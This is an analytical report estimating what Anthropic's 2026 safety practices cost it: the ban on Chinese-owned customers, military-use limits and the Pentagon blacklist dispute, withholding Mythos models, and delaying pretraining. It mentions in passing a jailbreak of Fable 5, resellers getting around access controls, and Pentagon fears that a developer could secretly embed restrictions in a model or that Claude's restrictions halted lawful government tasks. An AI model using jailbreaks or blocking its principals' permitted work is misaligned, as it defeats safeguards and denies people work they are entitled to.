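Outsiders can only check whether that is plausible. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers at the time, according to RTÉ. Even if they supplied all of its revenue, they paid about $18,000 a year on average, so $200 million would take roughly 11,000 average customers. A few very large customers are a likelier source. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect. If 100,000 engineers at companies like these each used $2,000 worth of Claude a year, that would account for the whole $200 million, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many did.

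Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who worked for 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest because American AI companies already faced barriers in China and Chinese groups were already choosing local AI. His view is compatible with the executive's, since $200 million was a modest sum for a company then valued at $183 billion.

If the refused customers' spending had grown as fast as everyone else's, the loss would now be $1.5 billion to $4.4 billion a year, the same 1.8% to 5.4% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate. That is probably too high, because Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance all make their own models and have good reason to use them. As with other refused sales, the lost profit is also smaller than the lost revenue.

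### Resellers

Some refused customers may have kept using Claude through resellers, which buy access in a permitted country and pass it on. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of what Anthropic's S-1 discloses about China, notes that third parties have circumvented the company's controls. In July 2026 Anthropic admitted that the ownership ban was hard to enforce and said it had begun blocking ways around it, according to *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a *Financial Times* investigation.

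If customers who spent $200 million a year moved 30% of that spending to resellers, Anthropic would lose $140 million a year rather than $200 million, and 30% of the use it wanted to stop would continue. Anthropic traced 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue to customers violating its policies, and some of that revenue may have come from such resellers.

Evasion can also leave Anthropic worse off than if it had kept the customer. A reseller that shares flat-rate subscriptions among many users may pay less per token than a business would. It also hides who is sending the requests, which makes misuse harder to trace than if an Alibaba subsidiary had signed up under its own name.

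### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do

OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had supplied AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having alleged links to China's military. The sales are legal because US export rules restrict particular entities and places, and Singapore isn't one of them (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026).

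OpenAI doesn't offer direct access in China. In other countries, it accepts Chinese-owned customers wherever it can monitor their use and detect distillation, according to InternetUA. In June it cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the US government. Google allows its AI products in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and it defended its sales to Chinese subsidiaries by citing "strong protections" (Combs, 2026, *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*). Google also conceded that restrictions based on location alone are easy to get around.

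Neither company has adopted Anthropic's practice. OpenAI acted against particular users it suspected of breaking its terms, while Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies even if they have done nothing wrong. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on resellers. From November 20, services that give other people direct access to its models need its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). That may help OpenAI find hidden customers in China, but the rule doesn't exclude companies based on who owns them.

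Microsoft sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud and has done business in China for decades. When OpenAI blocked API access from China in 2024, Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese companies from data centers outside the country. It is unclear whether Microsoft still does this, or whether it checks who owns its customers in other countries.

A location rule costs OpenAI little because it has no direct sales in mainland China. Under an ownership rule, OpenAI and Google would lose existing customers, perhaps including some that Anthropic turned away. Google may also sell advertising or cloud services to the same companies and not want to offend them. OpenAI and Google's decision not to adopt an ownership rule fits the hypothesis that rivals don't adopt costly practices. It also makes Anthropic's rule less effective, because Alibaba's Singapore unit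 can use Gemini instead of Claude.

### The export restrictions of June 2026

The US export order of June 12, 2026, which followed Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, was far broader than Anthropic's own rule. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

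| Customer | Location rule | Ownership rule | June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in Shanghai | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Served | Refused | Refused |
| French company in Paris | Served | Served | Refused |
| French engineer at a US bank in New York | Served | Served | Refused |
| American engineer at the same bank | Served | Served | Permitted, but cut off in practice |

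Anthropic complied but objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new launches. It does support giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic says it promised government testers earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside them and a "significant compute allocation".

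Anthropic's sales figures don't show how much the 19-day suspension cost. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that customers had used Fable for only three days, too short a time to depend on it, and that run-rate figures published more than two months apart can't isolate the effect. Anthropic was earning roughly $1 billion a week at the time. If Fable would have added 10% to that, the suspension cost about $270 million in sales (2.7 weeks × $100 million). At 2%, it cost about $54 million. Investors worried more that the government might impose another suspension. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) argued that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models.

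The suspension wasn't Anthropic's choice, so it doesn't count as the cost of a safety practice. Some critics, though, blame it on Anthropic's habit of warning about AI. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* count in which about 5 in every 1,000 words from the company and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. If the critics are right, speaking openly about risk can hurt a developer. But the count shows only that Anthropic talks about these subjects more. Warning less also didn't keep OpenAI clear of restrictions. Washington asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

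### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the government could stop it from serving customers linked to China, which would shrink its market, and that restrictions like those in June could return, last longer or cover more models. It also discloses that its measures for complying with export rules have sometimes failed and that it has voluntarily reported violations (all in Zhou's summary). Restrictions could damage Anthropic's reputation with customers, employees and investors even if the government later lifts them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

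Zhou's list of the main China-related disclosures includes no estimate of the revenue lost to the ownership rule. A loss of $200 million a year would equal about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company could reasonably have left it out.

If Congress or the president barred all American developers from selling to Chinese-owned companies, Anthropic would probably lose less than OpenAI or Google, because it already refuses most of these customers.

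### Is this a safety practice?

One objection to counting the ownership rule as a safety practice is that it is really national-security policy or competition. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) described the rule's purpose as keeping a US adversary from advancing in AI and noted that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China. In its announcement, Anthropic also complained that the barred companies could use Claude to compete with American ones.

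Anthropic replies that AI can't be developed safely unless companies keep authoritarian governments from misusing it. It adds in its S-1 that a company that distills a model can reproduce the model's abilities without its safety controls. The filing also describes a Chinese state-supported group that used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations in 2025, though Zhou stresses that the attribution is Anthropic's own.

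Distillation is the stronger argument for refusing Chinese-owned customers. A distilled copy of Claude without its filters could help anyone, including people with no connection to China. But OpenAI tries to prevent distillation by monitoring for it, which doesn't require refusing every Chinese-owned business. The hacking case is weaker support for an ownership rule, because state hackers can open accounts under false names and don't need a corporate subsidiary.

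The rule could help the companies it is meant to hold back. Weiss Ratings makes this argument about US controls on chipmaking equipment, which have pushed Samsung and SK Hynix to qualify Chinese toolmakers for their factories in China. Businesses that can't buy Claude may similarly buy Chinese models instead, though the effect is probably small while OpenAI and Google still sell to them.

The rule still counts as a safety practice, because preventing misuse is one of its purposes. The mixed motives matter more for estimating its cost. If the rule made it harder for a Chinese competitor to copy Claude, it protected some of Anthropic's future sales, so its net cost was lower than the revenue the company gave up.

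## Limits on military use and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At first, this put at risk a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars that year.

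### From a contract term to a blacklist

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned the two disputed uses. Anthropic could enforce the ban only through its contract, because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to prevent the banned uses. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the $200 million agreement in July 2025.

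That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, traded draft contract language for three months, while Amodei and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in public.

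| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in all Pentagon contracts for AI services |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept it |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | Trump tells all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth tells military contractors to stop all business with the company |
| March 3 | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
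| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the government's actions |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend a parallel designation |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the parallel designation, 2–1 |
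| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The courts could reach opposite results because the Pentagon had used two laws. Lin's ruling covers the designation under a 2010 law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The D.C. Circuit ruled on a designation under a 2018 law. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Defense Department work. When the courts first split in April, the trade publication MeriTalk noted that contractors could still use Claude for other work and other agencies could still buy it.

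The full court had not decided by November 20 whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools. In its view, a supplier that adds its own limits constrains commanders in ways that Congress did not. Joel Thayer defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control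 over lawful uses.

The Pentagon also had reasons to distrust Anthropic in particular. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to one of the limits only if officials called the company for permission in real time. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, a use the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. Michael feared at first that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change its behavior during an operation. Government lawyers later focused instead on the danger that the company might secretly build restrictions into an updated model.

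The D.C. Circuit majority found the Pentagon's fears reasonable. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In April, the same court had been unwilling to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during an active conflict.

Anthropic replied that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests every new model before use. Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to the disputed operation. Lin accepted this evidence and found that the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude as a product essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a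 deal.

Anthropic's technical evidence is stronger against the fear of a remote shutdown than against the fear of a doctored update, because tests can miss a hidden restriction. But tests can miss one in any developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the Pentagon could trust the company. Both sides accept that the Pentagon can buy its AI elsewhere.

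### Three layers of cost

Anthropic's executives estimated the harm in sworn declarations in March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main figures. Several are in annual recurring revenue, meaning sales the company expects to repeat each year.

| Layer | Harm described under oath |
|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | Loss of more than $150 million in recurring revenue from existing and expected contracts |
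| Other agencies and contractors | More than $500 million in expected public-sector recurring revenue at risk; loss of 50% to 100% of revenue from defense contractors; loss of a possible $100 million in sales after a partner switched models for a Food and Drug Administration project |
| Private customers | Disruption to negotiations worth $180 million; one $15 million contract paused; another cut from $10 million to $5 million |

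The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. That was small for Anthropic, which takes in that much in a little over a day at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic stood to lose more in future government sales, because its recurring revenue from the public sector had quadrupled between December and January.

Lin's injunction ended the wider ban after 27 days, which limited the second layer of harm. A rough estimate of the government sales lost so far starts from the $500 million and assumes that it includes the $150 million from the Pentagon:

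- Pentagon sales, March 3 to December 5: $150 million × 277/365 = $114 million
- other public-sector sales, February 27 to March 26: $350 million × 27/365 = $26 million

The total is $140 million, or about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It is too low if agencies still avoided Claude after the injunction, which did not require them to buy it, and too high if the Pentagon kept paying while it phased Claude out. The two court records conflict on whether the contracts had ended. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts, but the government later argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

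The estimate also leaves out contractors, who may avoid Claude even where the law allows it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Losses among private customers are the hardest to measure. ArcaMax reported that more than 100 companies contacted Anthropic with doubts about continuing to work with it, and that a financial company paused talks over a $50 million contract. Those talks may be part of the $180 million in the table, and they may resume. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the quarter after the designation, so customers can't have left in large numbers, but it could still have lost several hundred million dollars in business.

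### Why the estimates reach billions

Chief financial officer Krishna Rao gave the largest figure, a possible loss of "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Extracts from Rao's declaration in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* show that it depends on how customers interpret the government's actions. If they stop using Claude only in work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars are at risk. The loss is far larger if they believe that any business with Anthropic endangers their own government contracts. Rao's team adjusted for how likely customers were to take this broader view, which for each group of customers amounts to:

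expected loss = planned spending × chance of the broader view × share of spending cut

Suppose one group plans to spend $10 billion and would cut 75% of it under the broader view. The expected loss is $1.5 billion if that view has a 20% chance, and $375 million if it has a 5% chance. In March, nobody could reliably predict how frightened customers would be.

Anthropic also had a reason to estimate high, because to get emergency relief it had to show that it would suffer harm that a later court victory could not repair. The penalty for perjury is a much stronger check on a verifiable statement, such as that a customer halved its contract, than on a forecast that revenue "could" fall by billions. Such a forecast is hard to prove false whatever happens.

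Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei publicly assured customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected. He was describing what the designation legally covered, while Rao was forecasting how customers would react, so both statements could be true, though each also suited its audience. The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei in finding the amount of harm unclear, and called the risk "relatively contained". Lin accepted Rao's forecast because the government had offered nothing to rebut it. Rao's forecast assumed that the full ban would stand, but the injunction prevented that, so the forecast was never tested.

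Anthropic was vaguer with investors. Its prospectus warned that the government's actions could cause "material revenue losses", Business Standard reported, and Nolan adds that customers might demand extra contractual protections. Neither account includes a dollar estimate.

### The price of the limits and the price of the reaction

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so. If the dispute had ended with the Pentagon switching suppliers, the two limits would have cost Anthropic its Pentagon sales, which it estimated at about $150 million a year. Most of the other harm to Anthropic came from the government's reaction.

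Anthropic had little way to predict that reaction when it wrote the limits. The Pentagon later cleared the company for classified work with those limits in place. Lin also found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

By February 24, however, Hegseth had told the company what would happen if it refused, so keeping the limits two days later was more expensive than writing them. If Anthropic had expected a 50% chance of losing $2 billion, the expected cost of the government's reaction would have been $1 billion, ten times the Pentagon agreement's maximum annual revenue.

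The courts also disagree about what provoked the government. Lin found that it punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon in public. If so, much of the harm came from speaking out, and a developer that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because it considered a contract term essential and Anthropic refused it. On that view, refusing is itself risky, and any developer considering similar limits has to take that risk into account. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

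Political retaliation could go well beyond lost contracts. Anthropic told investors that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in visa decisions for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). At a hearing in March, a government lawyer declined to promise no further action against the company before the next hearing (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*). These risks also come from Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation, so they can't all be attributed to the two limits.

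The refusal also brought some benefits. Amodei told employees that Anthropic had reached second place in the app store, and the D.C. Circuit cited this as a sign that the company had gained financially. But a ranking doesn't show how many people subscribed. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need 625,000 extra subscribers for a full year to replace $150 million in Pentagon revenue. There is no reliable count of the people who subscribed or took jobs at Anthropic because of the dispute.

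### What rivals accepted

Hegseth's January memo applied to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand in any new contract. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. He had an incentive to say this in a negotiation, and it doesn't show what the other companies' contracts contained.

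OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he later apologized for the memo's tone. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since he ran a rival that had just lost the Pentagon's business. If the layer is a filter that blocks autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, it could restrain the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract term, which Anthropic had no way to enforce. If it blocks only what the law already forbids, it adds little. It is unclear which is closer to the truth, and therefore whether OpenAI kept comparable limits or gave them up.

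Google's and xAI's terms are best treated as unknown. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but they acted personally and their employers made no commitment.

If rivals did accept unrestricted lawful use, they probably did so because they wanted the Pentagon's business, including whatever Anthropic was about to lose. Fear of a blacklist can't explain the contracts they signed before late February, when Hegseth first threatened to blacklist Anthropic. Any developer now considering limits on military use also has Anthropic's experience as a warning.

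## Withholding a finished model from general sale

Anthropic had a Mythos-class model in February 2026 but did not put one on general sale until June 9. From April, only a small group of organizations had access, which they used to defend their software. The delay probably postponed a few hundred million dollars in sales, or less if Anthropic had too few chips to serve more customers. In November the company announced another hold, with no end date.

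### What Anthropic held back

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose skill at coding also made it very good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers don't know about) by the time Anthropic announced it. Models of this class can also carry out several stages of an attack, such as scouting a network, breaking in and moving from one machine to the next.

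A data leak revealed the model in March, and in April Anthropic gave cybersecurity professionals access to it through Project Glasswing (Fortune, 2026). The program began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Google therefore had access to Anthropic's best model before most of Anthropic's customers did. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

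According to the model-comparison site LLM Stats, Anthropic held Mythos back because of the model's offensive cyber abilities, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to.

The table shows what the models cost, both per token and for an exchange of average length in Anthropic's 2025 sample.

| Model | Who could buy it | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Average exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
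| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anyone | $5 / $25 | 11 cents |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Glasswing participants | $25 / $125 | 56 cents |
| Fable 5 (June) | Anyone | $10 / $50 | 22 cents |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Vetted organizations | $10 / $50 | 22 cents |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Vetted defenders and life scientists | from $8 / $40 | 18 cents |

Glasswing participants paid the April price only after using up their free credits, according to WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access*. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits, enough for about 180 million average exchanges, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

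The hold gave defenders about two months to find and fix flaws before the public could buy a model of this class. It also gave Anthropic time to build the filters it put on Fable 5. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the filters on almost any request, and found none. Amazon's researchers found a narrower jailbreak within days of the launch. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits. Defenders therefore had a head start of about six months over anyone using GLM-5.3.

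### How much revenue the hold postponed

Customers who couldn't buy Mythos could still buy Opus, so the estimate should count only the extra they would have spent:

postponed revenue = sales during the hold × share of spending that would have moved to Mythos × extra spending on that share − payments by selected customers

The hold lasted about four months if it began in February, but Anthropic would have needed some of that time for testing anyway. The hold was eight weeks if counted from mid-April, around when the partners got access, or thirteen if counted from early March. Anthropic took in about $7 billion over the eight weeks and $10 billion over the thirteen, based on its average rates for the first two quarters.

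When the price rises, customers buy fewer tokens, so their spending rises less than the price does. At Fable's price, twice that of Opus, a customer who used 25% fewer tokens would spend 50% more than on Opus (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). At the preview price, five times that of Opus, a customer who used 70% fewer tokens would also spend 50% more (5 × 0.3 = 1.5).

| Estimate | Sales during the hold | Share that moves | Extra spending on that share | Postponed revenue |
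|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $7 billion | 10% | 40% | $280 million |
| Middle | $7 billion | 25% | 50% | $875 million |
| High | $10 billion | 50% | 100% | $5 billion |

The selected customers probably paid little during these months because of the credits. If they used all $100 million in credits and then spent another $100 million, the estimates fall to about $180 million, $775 million and $4.9 billion.

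Of the three inputs, the share of spending that moves affects the result most, because its high estimate is five times its low one. The length of the hold changes the result by less than half. Only Anthropic could make a good guess at the share, based on how quickly customers moved to earlier models.

The high estimate is hard to believe. It assumes that a Mythos-class model on general sale would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 50%. Fable 5 was on sale for nearly all of the third quarter, when revenue grew 47%, so on that assumption nothing else Anthropic did that quarter contributed to growth. Fable's strict filters and data retention rule put off some buyers, and an unrestricted Mythos might have sold better. But Anthropic grew much faster in the second quarter, even though it withheld Mythos for most of it. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that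 the company also made its first operating profit that quarter.

Some of the postponed revenue also came in later, from work that customers could put off until Fable went on sale.

Amodei instead stressed the loss of much of Anthropic's lead over its rivals. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes the November essay in which Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". A hold of two or three months could therefore use up most of a lead. Anthropic kept some of its lead, since Fable 5 still beat competing models on nearly all the benchmarks the company reported in June.

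A developer can also keep using a model it won't sell. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using Mythos 5 and a stronger model, known only as "Model 2", for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Anthropic used Mythos the same way in the spring, it gave up sales but kept much of the model's value for its own research. Anthropic would then lose less by withholding the model, but withholding it from customers would also do little to slow development of the next one.

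### Was Anthropic short of chips?

All of these estimates assume that Anthropic could have served the extra demand, and this assumption matters more than any input in the formula. If Anthropic had no spare chips, every Mythos customer would have displaced an Opus customer, and withholding Mythos might have cost almost nothing.

There is good evidence that chips were scarce. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay for their use until the company had "sufficient capacity" to restore it. Capacity was probably no easier to find in April. Around the same time, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter, described a reported contract for Anthropic to rent computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month. The price is about 80% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first quarter, so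 the company probably needed the chips badly.

A shortage of chips may therefore be one of the other reasons that Mowshowitz suspected behind Amodei's list of costly decisions.

However, a shortage doesn't make withholding free if the new model earns more from each chip than the old one:

gain per chip-hour = (Mythos price × Mythos tokens per hour) − (Opus price × Opus tokens per hour)

At five times the price of Opus, Mythos would have earned the same revenue per chip if each chip produced a fifth as many tokens per hour as it did running Opus. If each chip produced a third as many, Mythos would have earned 67% more, and Anthropic could have made money by moving chips from Opus to Mythos. Outsiders don't know how fast either model actually ran. The price of Mythos-class models fell 60% between April and June, which could mean either that they had become cheaper to run or that the April price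 included a large profit. Anthropic would clearly have gained by selling Mythos more widely in the spring only in the second case.

If chips had been the only problem in April, Anthropic could have limited the model on subscriptions instead of withholding it from everyone. In June it did this with Fable, which it sold without such limits to API customers and to companies that pay for what they use.

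A chip shortage also can't explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5 after June. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model at the same price, so either takes about the same computing power to serve. Anthropic sold Fable 5, the filtered version, to anyone but required vetting for Mythos 5, which makes sense only if it was worried about misuse.

Anthropic probably held Mythos back in the spring both for safety and because it was short of chips. It would have done so for safety even with plenty of chips, but the shortage meant it gave up fewer sales. The true cost is therefore more likely to be between the low and middle estimates than above them, and it could be below the low estimate.

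### The open-ended hold

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Fable 5.2 had already launched, so the pause took no existing product away from customers. Anthropic also delayed training its next model, a separate decision with its own costs.

The new hold costs nothing until Anthropic has a finished model that it would otherwise sell. The company launched Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November, ten to twelve weeks apart. At that pace, the next model would be due in late January or early February 2027. If the filters are ready by then, Anthropic will have lost no sales because of the hold.

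If they aren't, the cost could rise quickly, because Anthropic is now much larger. Its October run rate equals $1.6 billion a week. Each week of waiting would postpone about $64 million in sales under the low assumptions used for Mythos, and about $200 million under the middle ones. The low figure is the better guide for a routine update. Even Model 2 was a smaller improvement than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so customers would have less reason to spend more on a modest upgrade to Fable.

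Tying the hold to the quality of the filters gives Anthropic a commercial reason to improve them. It also lets the company decide for itself when they are good enough, and a developer losing $200 million a week may be tempted to decide too early. Outsiders could check that decision more easily if Anthropic published the test results a filter must achieve before the hold ends.

### What OpenAI and Google did

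Limited release began long before Mythos. OpenAI released successively larger versions of GPT-2 in February, May and August 2019, as *Staged release* describes. In 2026, Anthropic's two main American rivals each restricted access to a top model.

| Model | When | Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Summer 2026 | Vetted partners only | Request from the US government |
| OpenAI's Astra | August–September 2026 | Slower launch, with the strongest cyber abilities at first only for trusted testers | Possible, then confirmed, "critical" cyber ability |
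| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | Selected users only | Unclear |

OpenAI's plan for Astra is closer to Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June than to Anthropic's withholding of Mythos in April. OpenAI had also slowed the launch because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, but by September 1 it was promising a broad release soon.

Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users on October 28, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of model ability. Google may have feared misuse, lacked chips or wanted feedback from early customers before a wider launch. Without a stated safety reason, the restriction is poor evidence that Google adopted Anthropic's practice.

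Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI. Project Glasswing showed that a developer could hold back its best model for two months and still grow very fast. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he was pleased to see the company's peers "come around" to positions it had advocated for years. But he was writing about policy, and his strategy depends on rivals following Anthropic's lead.

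The danger itself explains Astra better than copying does. OpenAI acted when its own model approached a level it defined as critical. It had already added protections for high cyber ability to GPT-5.4 in March, the month before Anthropic launched Glasswing. Both companies' models became good at hacking in the same year, so the companies could have reached similar restrictions independently.

Government pressure explains the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and may have affected Astra too. After the June export order, every developer knew that Washington could take a model off the market within days of its launch. Advance testing didn't rule out such an order, since agencies in the department that froze Fable had tested and approved it only days earlier, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).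 The shutdown frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). A developer that restricts access from the start gives up some sales but reduces the risk of cutting off customers who have come to rely on the model.

The risk of suspension lowers the net cost of a limited release. The high estimate for the cost of Fable's 19 days off the market is $270 million. If launching without limits carried a 20% chance of a suspension that costly, a limited release that prevented it would save $54 million on average. That is much less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a long hold might postpone, but it could justify withholding a few cyber abilities from a model otherwise on sale.

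OpenAI's handling of Astra counts as partial adoption, because OpenAI restricted the model in a similar way and for the same reason but did not withhold the whole model for as long. This approach also cost OpenAI less, since most customers could buy the model and never needed the abilities it reserved. This fits the hypothesis that rivals prefer cheaper practices, although the danger and the government's demands probably mattered more to OpenAI than the cost.

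## Delaying the training of the next model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next models from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. Depending on what customers do, the delay could cost the company almost nothing or several billion dollars in profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, but this is very weak evidence about the cost, because investors were also reacting to news about cryptography.

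### What Anthropic postponed

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Later stages shape its behavior and improve particular skills. They can't begin until pretraining produces a model, so starting pretraining late can delay the launch.

Anthropic delayed training to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human values and intentions. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no security incident prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

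Most of Anthropic's work continues during the delay, including sales of its current models and smaller research projects. Amodei expected the smaller projects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Besides the open-ended hold on new releases, Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model during further testing. Amodei called these two measures "costly delays" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

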